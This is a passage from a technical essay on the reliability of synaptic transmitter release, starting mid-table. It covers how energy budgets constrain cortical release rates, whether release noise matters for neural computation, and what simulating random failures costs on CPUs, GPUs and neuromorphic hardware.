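| 80% | 0.24 | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 × 10¹³ |

Lennie remarks that synaptic reliability has relatively little effect on the sustainable firing rate. That is fair, since the rate only doubles when *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.2. But the same change halves the number of releases, even though the energy saved by failures allows twice as many spikes to arrive at synapses.

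Multiplying the rate of 0.16 by some other value of *p* is therefore an error. At the working value of 0.3, that would give 5.3 × 10¹³ × 0.3 = 1.6 × 10¹³ releases per second. But if only 30% of arrivals cause a release, each spike uses less energy than Lennie assumed, and the same energy supports 0.21 spikes per second. His budget then allows 6.9 × 10¹³ arrivals and 2.1 × 10¹³ releases per second. The first estimate of releases is more than a fifth too low, and at *p* = 0.2 it would be a third too low.

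The mistake gets worse when spikes use little energy. In the last two columns, arrivals nearly triple as *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while releases drop by less than a third. If carrying a spike took no energy, the energy supply would fix the number of releases, and *p* would affect only the number of arrivals. An energy budget that uses modern figures for the energy per spike is thus closer to a measurement of releases than of arrivals. Getting an arrival count from it requires dividing by *p*, which adds the uncertainty in *p* to the estimate.

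None of this applies to a firing rate measured with electrodes. Attwell and Laughlin took their rate of 4 spikes per second from recordings in freely moving rats. Lowering *p* in their budget reduces the number of releases and the predicted energy use, but it doesn't change the number of spikes arriving at synapses, which is based on the recorded rate.

Attwell and Laughlin also allowed for the effect of firing rate on release probability, *p*. They cited values of 0.5 to 0.64 in cortex during slow stimulation, but used 0.25 for neurons firing 4 times per second. An estimate based on energy should likewise use a *p* that is plausible at the firing rate it yields.

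Errors in the energy budget affect these rates more than errors in release probability. The energy available for spikes is the difference between two large numbers, so a small change in either has a big effect. If the pumps took 40% of the cortex's energy instead of half, Lennie's rate would fall to 0.02 spikes per second, and at 60% it would rise to 0.30. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates 9.6 spikes per second, 60 times Lennie's figure, because its budget has about nine times as much power available for spikes and each spike uses about a sixth as much energy. A rate inferred from energy is best treated as a rough limit, and recordings should carry more weight where they sample neurons fairly.

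Some estimates calculate a number of events directly from energy use, without using a firing rate. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) describes one that Merkle made in 1989. Merkle divided 10 watts of usable power by 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, the energy needed to move a spike past one gap in an axon's insulation. That gives 2 × 10¹⁵ such steps per second, which he took to be about the number of synaptic operations. A spike passes these gaps whether or not a vesicle fuses at the end, so the result counts spikes arriving at synapses, if it counts synaptic events at all. It is also probably too high, because it assigns all 10 watts to carrying spikes and leaves none for receptors.

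### Energy and computation

A failed release uses between a tenth and a quarter as much energy as a successful one, but this is not a good reason to count it as that fraction of an operation. Most of the energy goes to charging the axon, and the amount depends on the axon's length, its thickness and the timing of its sodium and potassium currents. Howarth and colleagues cut the estimated energy of a spike by 69% without any new finding about what a synapse does when a spike arrives and release fails. Lennie's estimate for a human spike is 3.3 times the energy of a rat's, partly because the human spike travels further, and the extra distance does not justify counting more computation.

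Weighting events by energy would also have the odd result that a silent cortex does most of the computing of an active one. In Lennie's budget, maintaining resting voltages uses 38% of the cortex's energy, whereas pumping back the sodium and potassium moved by spikes and their effects uses 13%.

Levy and Calvert (2021) avoid this by defining computation before they add up the energy. In their audit of the human cortex, computation uses 0.1 watts and communication uses 3.5 watts, out of the 17 watts that the whole brain gets from glucose (a total that *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) also uses). Communication includes both spikes and transmitter release, so nearly all the energy that a failed release uses counts as communication. This follows from their definitions, and someone who regards the terminal's changing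 state as computation could classify the energy differently without changing the ATP figures.

Even if failed releases save energy overall, as some theories hold, that would not settle whether they count as computation, because a process can save energy whether or not it computes anything.

Energy can, however, limit how many releases there are. Each release uses 140,000 ATP, so the 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP per minute in Lennie's budget could support at most 4.6 × 10¹³ releases per second across the cortex, even if carrying spikes used no energy. This limit doesn't depend on *p*, but it would be about three times as high with the highest glucose consumption that Lennie found in the literature. A cortical release rate well above 10¹⁴ per second would therefore need either more energy than these measurements allow or much smaller receptor currents.

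## Whether the randomness has to be reproduced

Counting releases requires only their average number. A simulator can use mean substitution, which gives every arriving spike the average effect, but this removes the variation around that average. Whether mean substitution is safe depends on how much variation is lost and whether the brain uses that variation.

### How large the noise is

If *N* spikes arrive at contacts that release independently with the same probability, the number of releases has a mean of *Np* and a standard deviation of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)). Dividing one by the other gives

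relative noise = √((1 − *p*) / (*Np*))

For *p* = 0.25, this works out as follows:

| Arrivals | Mean releases | Standard deviation | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 55% |
| 50 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 14 | 5.5% |
| 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 4.3 × 10⁶ | 0.00002% |

The last row is the whole-brain example from the first section. Random release makes no practical difference to the whole-brain total, so it can matter only by affecting individual neurons.

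A neuron adds up far fewer spikes at a time than it has contacts. If it has 10,000 contacts that each receive 0.5 spikes per second, 5,000 spikes arrive per second. But each response fades quickly, and only about 50 spikes arrive in a window of 10 milliseconds. With 50 spikes, the relative noise is 24%.

Even noise of that size matters only if the neuron is close to its threshold. Suppose the neuron fires when at least 15 of the 50 arrivals cause a release. The average is 12.5 releases, so a simulator that uses the average never makes it fire, while the real neuron fires 25% of the time. If the threshold is 10 releases, the simulated neuron always fires and the real one fires 84% of the time. At a threshold of 5 or 25, the simulated and real neurons agree in more than 99% of cases.

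Rusakov and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a model of a hippocampal cell that receives 50 synchronous inputs and sits just below its firing threshold. The cell rarely fired until they added a 5% random variation to the size of each synaptic response. But it fired even more reliably when they doubled the density of sodium channels in the cell body, which makes the cell easier to excite, so the noise was useful because the threshold was too high.

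Correlations between inputs can make release noise more or less important. The variance in the number of releases has two parts:

variance = *p*² × variance of arrivals + *p*(1 − *p*) × mean arrivals

Mean substitution keeps the variance that comes from spike arrivals and removes the variance that comes from random release. If spikes arrive independently and at random, the variance in the number of arrivals equals the mean, and the share of input variance that survives is exactly *p*, the release probability. At *p* = 0.25, the simulator loses three-quarters of the variance in a neuron's input. If many neurons fire together, so that the variance of arrivals is ten times the mean, 77% survives at the same *p*, because most of the variance then comes from the spikes.

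Correlated failures make the total number of releases more variable. If the outcomes at 1,000 contacts had a pairwise correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would rise from 14 releases to 45, or 18% of the mean. Dürst and colleagues found that the neighbouring terminals they imaged did not fail together, which supports treating failures as independent, but they imaged too few pairs to detect a correlation as small as 0.01.

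### Failures as a way to save energy

One explanation for unreliable synapses is that reliable ones would deliver information that the receiving neuron can't pass on. Levy and Baxter (2002) developed this idea in *Energy-efficient neuronal computation via quantal synaptic failures*. They began with the output. If a neuron fires with probability *r* in each time step, its axon can carry at most *H* bits per step, where *H* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of its firing:

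*H* = −*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*)

A neuron that fires in 5% of time steps has an *H* of 0.29 bits. The information in its summed input, if the sum roughly follows a bell curve, is half the logarithm of the total variance divided by the noise variance. For sparse, independent arrivals, the noise is the part that mean substitution removes, and its share of the total is the failure rate, *f*. The input therefore carries ½ log₂(1/*f*) bits. Setting this equal to *H* gives

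*f* ≈ 4^(−*H*)

With *H* at 0.29, the best failure rate is 67%, so *p* is 0.33. More reliable synapses would use energy to pass on more information than the axon can carry, and less reliable ones would leave some of its capacity unused.

The result is close to the working value of 0.3, but it depends heavily on the length of the time step. A neuron that averages 0.5 spikes per second fires in 5% of time steps only if each step lasts 100 milliseconds. With 10-millisecond steps, it fires in 0.5% of them, and the formula gives a failure rate of 94%. The agreement with measured release probabilities is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

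If Levy and Baxter are right, the brain accepts noise to save energy and the noise does nothing useful, which favours mean substitution. Rusakov and colleagues add that a neuron with about 1,000 inputs receives roughly 1,000 times as much information as it can send, so release failures lose little information compared with what the neuron discards anyway.

Paprocki, Szczepanski and Kolbuk (2013), in *Information transmission efficiency in neuronal communication systems*, simulated networks of Levy and Baxter's model neuron and found that synaptic noise could as much as double transmission efficiency, especially when the neurons had low thresholds. A likely reason is that such neurons fire too readily when every input gets through. If so, raising the threshold might improve efficiency just as much, and the result favours neither method.

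The saving is less obvious at a single contact. Suppose a contact receives a spike in a fraction *r* = 5% of time steps, independently of what came before, and each spike causes a release with probability *p*. If *h*(*x*) is the entropy of an event with probability *x*, the releases carry *h*(*rp*) − *r* × *h*(*p*) bits per step about the incoming spikes. Rusakov and colleagues use this formula for a whole neuron. A perfectly reliable contact transmits 0.286 bits per step, and one with *p* = 0.25 transmits 0.056. Releases fall to a quarter but information falls to about a fifth, so each release carries 4.5 bits instead of 5.7.

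Failures can help a single contact transmit more information per vesicle when spikes come in clusters, because the later spikes in a cluster are partly predictable. *Enhancement of information transmission efficiency by synaptic failures* (Goldman, 2004) compared two model synapses with a perfectly reliable one. One model had a constant release probability, and the other depressed with use. For clustered inputs, both could transmit more information per vesicle than the reliable synapse. The depressing synapse transmitted more per vesicle than a constant one with the same average release probability, mainly because its releases were less random for a given input. A computer has no vesicles to save, so this favours mean substitution, provided that the average follows short-term plasticity.

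Mahajan and Nadkarni (2020), in *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off*, also found that recent activity matters. They modelled a hippocampal terminal that releases at most one vesicle per spike, and drove it with bursts of about 3 to 30 spikes like those of place cells. They measured how much information the number of releases in a burst carried about the signal that drove it, such as the neuron's firing rate. Facilitation made this information almost independent of the resting release probability. A simulator that fixed the release probability at its resting value would miss this effect. They did not compare random releases with their averages, so the study does not show which of the two a simulator should use.

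Zador (1998), in *Impact of synaptic unreliability on the information transmitted by spiking neurons*, modeled a neuron driven by independent, unreliable synapses and found that the information in its output fell smoothly as the synapses became less reliable. Several contacts per connection could make up for this, but only if the exact timing of spikes carried information. If only the number of spikes in a long window mattered, more reliable synapses reduced the information, perhaps because the neuron then fired more regularly.

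If the brain relies on spike timing, Zador's result favours mean substitution, since removing the failures would give each neuron a less noisy signal than it has in the brain. If the brain relies on spike counts, the variation that failures add to a neuron's firing might be worth keeping.

In *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, Harris, Engl and colleagues (2019) tested a related claim about efficiency at the connection from the thalamus to layer 4 of the visual cortex. They changed the synaptic conductance, which sets how much current flows into the receiving cell, and measured how much information the spikes of one thalamic axon carried about the cell's output. In both a detailed model and rat brain slices, the information per unit of energy was highest at the natural conductance.

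This supports the idea that synapses economise on energy, but it favours neither method of simulation. Harris and colleagues varied the size of the response, not the chance of release, and the synapses in their model never failed.

The energy account also depends on which energy use is included. Lu and colleagues found that a high release probability is more efficient for the terminal alone. Yuan and colleagues reply that a low probability can be best once the receiving cell's energy use is included too.

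Two papers from 2026 try to derive the amount of noise from an energy budget. Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, analysed five published sets of recordings from rat visual cortex and hippocampus, made before and after the synapses changed in strength. They asked how a connection could reach a given average response with the least noise for its energy, *E*, and settled on a cost with two terms:

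*E* = *β* × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/4) + (1 − *β*) × *n*

Here *p* is the probability of release at each site, *n* is the number of sites, and *β* sets the weight of each term. The first term represents the energy used to pump out calcium, and the second represents the energy used to maintain vesicles. Receptor currents, the largest use of energy in the previous section, can be left out because the comparison holds the average response fixed.

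In the quantal model, precision relative to the mean is *n* × *p*/(1 − *p*). When *n* and *p* are set to use the least energy for a given precision, both terms in the energy formula grow in proportion to total energy *E*, so *n* grows as *E* and *p*/(1 − *p*) as *E*⁴. Precision therefore grows as *E*⁵, and halving the variance takes only 15% more energy. The recorded synapses were close to this minimum.

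However, the researchers inferred the energy in this analysis from the recordings, in arbitrary units, and chose the two cost terms partly by how well they fitted. They also assumed that noise is an error that a synapse uses energy to reduce. Because the synapses have no task to perform, the paper supports neither mean substitution nor sampling over the other.

Stone (2026), in *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, combined the fifth-power rule with the standard formula for information in a noisy channel:

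information per spike = ½ log₂(1 + *bG*⁵)

*G* is the conductance relative to its natural value. For information per unit of energy to peak at *G* = 1, *b* must be 142, so the model has no adjustable parameters. It accounts for 77% of the variance in efficiency measurements by Harris's group over a 120-fold range of conductance. It also predicts 3.58 bits per spike at the natural conductance, close to an earlier measurement of 3.6 between the retina and the thalamus.

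A *b* of 142 means that the noise is only 8% of the mean response. With a release probability of 0.25 per site, a connection would need 427 independent sites to be that reliable, but the rat connections studied by Molnár and colleagues had about five. Stone's model may suit strong relay synapses, but it is hard to apply to a typical cortical contact. The model describes averages over long periods and doesn't represent individual releases, so it too gives no reason to prefer either method.

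### Networks trained with unreliable synapses

Studies of single synapses can't show whether noise harms or helps a network performing a task. In *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021) trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. Each synapse had a strength, *m*, and released with its own probability, *p*, so its average effect was *pm*.

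Training adjusted both the strength of each synapse and its release probability, *p*. If the correction to a synapse's average effect was large, *p* rose by 0.07. Otherwise it fell by 0.07, but never below 0.25. Synapses that mattered for the task thus tended to become reliable. Schug and colleagues compared this network with one that had no randomness and one in which every synapse had the same fixed *p*, equal to the first network's average after training. They measured information by how much the output revealed about the digit, and energy by the average strength of the synapses.

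The network with learned release probabilities extracted the most information per unit of energy, but the one with a fixed probability did worse than the one with no randomness. Random release by itself therefore made the network worse, and the benefit came from learning which synapses should be reliable.

The energy measure depends on *pm*, so replacing each random synapse in the trained network with its average would leave the measured energy unchanged. The saving came from the strengths that the network reached by training with random releases. Schug and colleagues did not report how well the trained network recognised digits with averaged synapses, which would have been the most direct test of mean substitution. Their result mildly favours mean substitution in a network that has finished learning, and favours neither method during learning.

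Another experiment tested whether release probabilities could protect old memories. The network learned to tell odd from even digits in five stages, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Synapses with a high release probability, *p*, learned more slowly, and once *p* passed a set level, it stayed fixed. This reduced forgetting. In a control network, a hidden variable followed the same rule and slowed learning in the same way, but the actual release probability stayed at 0.5. The control network's accuracy was 1.4 percentage points lower, and 5.6 points lower on a harder version of the task. Since both networks released at random, the difference shows the value of varying *p* between synapses but is little evidence about the value of the randomness itself.

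Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024), in *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, gave the network control over the noise. Their network had two hidden layers of 100 units and also classified MNIST digits. Each synapse's strength varied from one use to the next along a bell curve, and training adjusted both its mean and its standard deviation, *σ*. The training minimised

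errors + cost of strong synapses + *c* × the sum of *σ*^(−*ρ*) over all synapses

The last term penalizes precision. Malkin and colleagues tried four values of *ρ* between ½ and 2, which represent the energy used to pump calcium, maintain vesicle membrane, support the vesicles with protein filaments, and move them into place.

As *c* rose, the synapses became noisier and accuracy fell, whichever energy cost was used. For the same average noise, accuracy was considerably higher when each synapse could have its own *σ* than when all shared one, because training kept the important synapses precise. Noise saved energy in this network but only ever reduced accuracy, which favours mean substitution. The bell-shaped noise is less abrupt than all-or-none release, but the network could not otherwise benefit from either.

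In the trained network, synapses with more active inputs were less noisy, and Malkin and colleagues point to recordings from the visual cortex of living animals that show the same pattern. This could mean that busy contacts have a higher release probability, *p*, than quiet ones, contrary to the indirect evidence from the calyx of Held. But having more release sites would also reduce the noise.

### Random release as part of the computation

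On a rival account, the brain would work less well without random release. One version holds that the randomness reflects uncertainty about how strong a synapse should be, since its strength is an estimate based on limited experience. If synapses with less certain estimates vary more, each spike in effect samples one plausible strength, and the spread of the results could indicate to other brain areas how reliable those results are.

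The patterns that Malkin and colleagues found match this idea. A synapse with a busy input has had more opportunities to learn its correct strength, so its strength should be more certain and less variable. But their network produced the same pattern just by saving energy. They conclude that the brain may use noise to reason about uncertainty, or may merely look as if it does. Only the first possibility favours sampling, and to test it researchers would need to find out whether later stages of processing use the information about uncertainty in the noise.

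A second version is that the noise lets a network sample, meaning that it produces each possible answer about as often as that answer is likely to be right. Neftci, Pedroni and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines*, built such a network with 1,294 neurons. Of these, 784 represented the pixels of an MNIST image, 10 represented the possible digits, and 500 were hidden units connected to all the others. Each synapse transmitted a given spike with probability 0.5, and the failures were almost the only source of randomness.

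The spiking version misclassified 4.4% of test images. A conventional network of the same size, with the randomness in its units instead of its synapses, misclassified 4.7%. An earlier spiking network by Neftci and colleagues, which injected noise into each neuron, misclassified 8.1%. When they showed the newer spiking network half of a digit, it usually filled in the other half correctly.

This is the clearest case for sampling among these studies. If average strengths replaced the random releases, the network would lose nearly all its randomness and could no longer produce a range of answers. But sampling takes time, and the network still got more than 13% of its answers wrong after 50 milliseconds. Its error reached the minimum of 4.2% only after about 250 milliseconds.

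The comparison doesn't show that the noise has to come from synapses, because the conventional network sampled nearly as well with noise in its units. The large improvement over the earlier spiking network came partly because random failures kept neurons from firing in step, and firing in step had interfered with learning.

The third benefit of failures was regularisation, which kept the network from memorising accidental details of the training images. The conventional network began to get worse with further training, partly because it memorised such details, while the network with random synapses did not. This benefit came with slower learning, as the spiking network needed 512,000 image presentations, whereas the group's earlier network reached its best performance after 15,000.

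Regularisation is a reason to keep the randomness while a network learns, but not necessarily afterwards. Engineers often train networks with dropout, a related technique that switches off units at random, and normally use average strengths after training. A brain never stops learning, so a simulation might need random release throughout if it had to learn as a brain does, but might not if it only had to reproduce what a brain can already do.

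Rusakov and colleagues list other possible uses of noise. It could make behaviour less predictable, which helps against an opponent, or encourage exploration, as it may in birds learning to sing. Noise also makes a neuron's response to its input more gradual. In the example with a threshold of 15 releases, a neuron with average strengths switches from never firing to always firing at 60 arrivals. With random release, it fires 25% of the time at 50 arrivals and about 80% at 70. Adjusting the threshold changes the number of arrivals at which the neuron with average strengths switches, but can't make the switch gradual.

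They also give reasons to doubt that any of this depends on synapses. Activity in networks of neurons can be chaotic, with tiny differences growing quickly. This already supplies a lot of noise, so a little more from failed releases may neither help nor hurt much. Their review favours neither method overall, but it suggests that mean substitution is riskiest where a neuron's average input stays below its threshold and fluctuations trigger its spikes. In many current theories, this is the usual state of the cortex.

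### Noise for each neuron instead of each synapse

Even if the brain needs the noise, a simulator may not have to decide the outcome of every arrival. When many synapses act on one neuron, the sum of their random effects closely follows a bell curve. Neftci and colleagues use this to replace all the separate random outcomes with a single one per neuron:

input = sum of *pw* + *η* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × sum of *w*²)

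The sums run over the synapses at which a spike has just arrived, *w* is the effect of a release, and *η* is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term is mean substitution, and the second restores the variance that this substitution removes. The noise still depends on which inputs are active, as it does in the brain.

The usual rule of thumb is that the approximation holds if the expected numbers of releases and failures are both above five. At *p* = 0.25, this requires more than 20 arrivals. The neuron with 50 arrivals in 10 milliseconds meets this condition, but a single dendritic branch with ten arrivals does not. If branches combine their inputs more like AND or OR than addition, a simulator would have to treat the releases on each branch separately.

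The approximation also ignores how release on one spike affects release on the next. In the example from Maass and Zador, a contact that releases on the first of two spikes cannot release on the second. The contact therefore releases at most once, and the variance in its number of releases is less than a third of what independent releases with the same average probabilities would give. A simulator that drew fresh noise for each spike would make a burst look less reliable than it is. To avoid this, it would need to record which contacts had just released.

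## What a failed release costs a computer

If one spike reaches 10,000 contacts, each with a release probability of 0.25, about 2,500 will release transmitter and 7,500 will fail. In a computer simulation, the failures can account for most of the computation or almost none of it, depending on the algorithm.

### One spike at 10,000 contacts

With mean substitution, the program adds each contact's average effect to the receiving cell's input, which takes 10,000 additions. The number would be the same at *p* = 0.9 or *p* = 0.01, because the program does one addition for every arrival.

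The obvious way to reproduce individual releases is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each contact and add the full effect of a release only if the number is below *p*. Simulating the spike then takes 10,000 draws, 10,000 comparisons and 2,500 additions. This avoids 7,500 additions but requires 20,000 other operations.

A third method jumps straight from one release to the next. If every contact has the same *p*, the distance between successive releases on the list follows the geometric distribution, and the program can draw it directly. It takes a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and computes

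gap = log(*U*) / log(1 − *p*), rounded up

If *U* is 0.5, the formula gives 2.4, which rounds up to 3, so two contacts fail and the third releases. Processing the whole spike takes about 2,500 draws, 2,500 gap calculations and 2,500 additions, and the program never visits a contact that fails.

*A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) describes BrainPy, a simulator that uses such jumps to choose which cells a neuron connects to. The logarithm is slow to compute, so BrainPy instead draws a whole number uniformly between 1 and 2/*p* − 1, which is about ten times faster. At *p* = 0.25, the number ranges from 1 to 7 and the average gap is 4, as it should be. But the gaps are too regular for modelling release. The contact right after one that released would release 14% of the time instead of 25%, and the total number of releases per spike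 would have a standard deviation of about 25 instead of 43.

Even exact jumping doesn't always take less work than mean substitution. At *p* = 0.25, it does only if a draw and a gap calculation together take less work than three additions. At *p* = 0.05, the limit rises to 19 additions, so the method suits unreliable contacts best.

*Efficient Reward-Based Structural Plasticity on a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype* (2019) reports that generating one random number on a chip designed for simulating neurons took 42 clock cycles in software and 5 with a hardware generator. At those speeds, drawing a number for every contact would take 420,000 cycles per spike in software or 50,000 with the hardware generator. Jumping would take 105,000 or 12,500, not counting logarithms. Mean substitution needs only 10,000 if an addition takes one cycle. Dropout has a similar problem on graphics processors. According to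 *Reducing the Cost of Dropout in Flash-Attention by Hiding RNG with GEMM* (2024), generating random numbers takes up most of dropout's computation, and the slowdown has limited its use.

However, a draw can use fewer bits than a full-length random number. At *p* = 0.25, a contact needs only two random bits and releases if both are 1. A processor that handles 64 bits at once can decide whether each of 64 contacts releases by combining two random 64-bit numbers with one AND operation, so 10,000 contacts need 314 such numbers. Setting *p* to the nearest 1/256 would take about 1,250 numbers. The program still has to find the 1s in the result, but this method supports Carlsmith's expectation that sampling would take little computation. A strict count of FLOPs would exclude these steps because they are integer operations, though the machine still has to perform them.

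The bell-curve method from the previous section replaces the separate draws with one draw per receiving cell in each time-step. It requires two sums, for the mean and the variance, so this spike takes 20,000 additions whatever the value of *p*.

At 0.5 spikes per second, a program that updates every synapse every millisecond runs 2,000 steps per spike, so the 10,000 contacts take 20 million updates per spike, whether or not releases fail. Drawing random numbers can double the number of operations, as in the non-spiking version of Neftci and colleagues' network, which needs about one random number for each multiplication at every step. The model on the SpiNNaker 2 prototype also draws a random number for each synapse every millisecond, but it uses the number to make the synapse drift slowly, not to make releases fail.

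### Contacts with different probabilities

Real contacts differ in *p*, so the jumping method needs an extra step. Suppose the average *p* is still 0.25 but the highest is 0.5. The program can jump as if every contact had *p* = 0.5, which lands it on about 5,000 of them, and then accept each with probability *p*/0.5. A contact with *p* = 0.1 is landed on for half of all spikes and accepted on a fifth of those, so it releases on 10% of spikes.

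Each proposal now takes two random draws, one for the gap and one for the test, so the total is back to 10,000. Dürst and colleagues imaged terminals with release probabilities as high as 0.99 at 2 millimolar calcium, and gaps drawn at that rate would land on nearly every contact.

Sorting the contacts into groups with similar release probabilities recovers part of the saving. If 8,000 contacts have an average probability of 0.2 and a maximum of 0.25, and the other 2,000 have an average of 0.45 and a maximum of 0.5, jumping through each group separately takes 3,000 proposals and 6,000 draws.

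| Method | Random draws | Comparisons and gap calculations | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean substitution | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| One draw per contact | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Jumping, equal *p* | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Jumping, *p* up to 0.5, one group | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Jumping, *p* up to 0.5, two groups | 6,000 | 6,000 | 2,500 |
| Bell-curve noise | One per receiving cell per step | 0 | 20,000 |
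| Average weights, every contact updated every millisecond | 0 | 0 | 20 million |

Total work scales with the number of releases only under jumping, and fully only when contacts have similar release probabilities. Deciding each contact separately takes more work than mean substitution, even though three-quarters of the contacts release nothing. Multiplying arrivals by *p* to estimate a computer's workload therefore assumes jumping, which few simulators use.

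### Contacts whose state changes

Short-term plasticity seems to rule out skipping failures, because every arriving spike changes the state of its contact. If each contact had its own plasticity parameters, a program using the averaged equations of Tsodyks and colleagues would have to update *u* and *x* at all 10,000 contacts, which would take more arithmetic than the additions.

But all the contacts on an axon receive the same spikes. If they also have the same parameters, *u* and *x* are the same at every contact, and the program can update them once per spike for the whole axon. BrainPy uses this shortcut. If the parameters depend on the type of receiving cell, the program needs one update per type.

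Random release makes an axon's contacts differ, because those that have just released have fewer vesicles. In the rule of Maass and Zador, the facilitation term *C* depends only on spikes, so the program can still use one value for the whole axon. It needs a separate value of the vesicle term *V* for each contact, because *V* depends on that contact's own releases. But a failure doesn't interrupt the recovery of *V*, and the program can calculate that recovery later from the elapsed time.

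A simulator can therefore leave failed contacts alone even with plasticity. It jumps between contacts using the release probability of a fully rested contact, which is the highest possible at that moment, and looks up *V* only where it lands. In the earlier worked example of that rule, the second of two spikes would produce about 6,300 proposed releases and 3,000 actual releases among 10,000 contacts. The saving is smaller than at rested contacts because many proposed releases land on contacts that are still empty.

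A computer can't postpone the update if something else needs the result immediately. In the spiking network of Neftci and colleagues, the learning rule changed a synapse's weight even when the synapse had dropped the spike, which made learning faster. When a release fails in that network, the computer skips an addition but must still do the learning update.

On the receiving side, if all responses in a cell decay exponentially at the same rate, BrainPy keeps one running total per cell. Each release adds one number to the total, and the decay takes one multiplication per cell per time-step. This reduces the 40 FLOPs that Sarpeshkar allowed for each response to about one, so skipping the response when a release fails saves much less. In the earlier formula, with *a* = 2 and *p* = 0.25, it cuts the average from 3 FLOPs per arrival to 2.25, compared with a cut from 42 to 12 at 40 FLOPs per response.

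### What large simulators do

Large brain simulations generally deliver each spike to all of the firing neuron's synapses. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) describes how NEST, a widely used open-source simulator, does this. For each spike, the program goes through a stored list of the neuron's synapses. For each synapse, it reads the weight, the delay and the address of the receiving neuron, then adds the weight to a buffer that holds the receiving neuron's incoming signals. The synapses in the paper's test have fixed weights and never fail.

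Two simulations at the scale of a human brain give each neuron its own random background input, so their randomness comes from neurons rather than synaptic contacts. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same number of neurons with 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen.

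CerebroSim can nevertheless generate random numbers for each synapse whenever a spike arrives. Storing trillions of synapses takes a lot of memory, so the program can instead recreate a neuron's targets, weights and delays each time it fires, using a seed that always gives the same synapses. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original, and Feng and colleagues report that regeneration had a negligible effect on running time. A machine that can regenerate several properties of a synapse at each spike could presumably draw one more random number to decide whether the synapse releases.

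That seems at odds with the cycle counts from the SpiNNaker 2 prototype, but LineShine has arithmetic to spare. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per second, which is only about 1% of the peak for the nodes it used. The extra draws would raise the operation count without necessarily making the simulation slower. (The 2.4 × 10¹⁶ is the machine's working speed. It is not the number of FLOPs needed for each second of brain activity, which also depends on how long the machine takes to simulate that second.)

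### Fetching the weights

Feng and colleagues say that memory access, not arithmetic, is the main limit on spike delivery. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, reached the same conclusion about their human-scale simulations. Each synapse in NEST takes up a few tens of bytes, and the program does very little with them once they reach the processor. A neuron's synapses are stored next to each other in memory, but the receiving neurons' buffers are scattered, so almost every addition needs data from an unpredictable location.

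Energy use on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of spiking neurons, follows a similar pattern. Oh and Lee (2026), in *SpikeBill*, estimate that on Intel's Loihi 2 chip, reading a weight from memory takes about 26 times the energy usually assumed for an addition. With one addition as the unit, and leaving out the random draws for now, the spike at 10,000 contacts takes:

| Method | Weight reads | Additions | Energy |
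|---|---|---|---|
| Mean substitution | 10,000 | 10,000 | 270,000 |
| One draw per contact, *p* stored with the weight | 10,000 | 2,500 | 262,500 |
| Jumping, equal *p* | 2,500 | 2,500 | 67,500 |

If the program has to fetch a contact's record to find its *p*, it has already done the step that uses the most energy before it can determine whether the release failed. Skipping 7,500 additions then saves less than 3%, and 10,000 random draws would almost certainly use up more than that. Jumping to the next successful release also avoids the reads for the failures, so it saves more when reads use more energy. It would still use less energy than mean substitution even if each draw and gap calculation took as much as 80 additions.

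The ratio of 26 is uncertain because Oh and Lee adjusted their Loihi 2 estimates to match one published measurement, and the resulting model underestimated another workload by a factor of 11 to 22. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ratio. Even if a read took only five times as much energy as an addition, drawing a random outcome for each contact would save just an eighth of the energy, not counting the energy used by the draws.

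On an ordinary processor, jumping saves fewer reads than the table suggests, because memory arrives in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. If a block holds two synapses with *p* = 0.25, at least one releases 44% of the time, so the program skips 56% of the blocks rather than 75%. With four synapses per block, it skips only 32%. The program needs the scattered buffers only for releases, so even one that draws a random number for every contact avoids three-quarters of those visits. For NEST, that could be the larger saving.

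Nallathambi and Chandrachoodan (2020), in *Probabilistic spike propagation for FPGA implementation of spiking neural networks*, built hardware that uses random failures to avoid memory reads. They treated each weight as a probability of transmission and sorted every neuron's synapses from strongest to weakest. For each spike, the hardware sets one random threshold and delivers the spike only to synapses whose weights exceed it. It can stop at the first synapse that fails, since the later ones are weaker.

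Memory accesses per spike fell from 1,200 to 240 in a network that recognised handwritten digits, and from 1,024 to 250 in one that classified small colour photographs. The digit network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.55% to 98.43% after 100 time-steps. The photograph network's accuracy fell from 74.35% to 72.4% after 200 steps, but the gap narrowed to 0.7 points after 600.

Using a shared threshold for all the contacts on an axon requires very few random numbers, but it makes their failures strongly correlated. If all 10,000 contacts had *p* = 0.25, they would all release on a quarter of spikes and all fail on the rest. Each receiving cell would still get the right average input, but cells that share an input would receive it or miss it together. The neighbouring terminals that Dürst and colleagues imaged did not release and fail together in this way.

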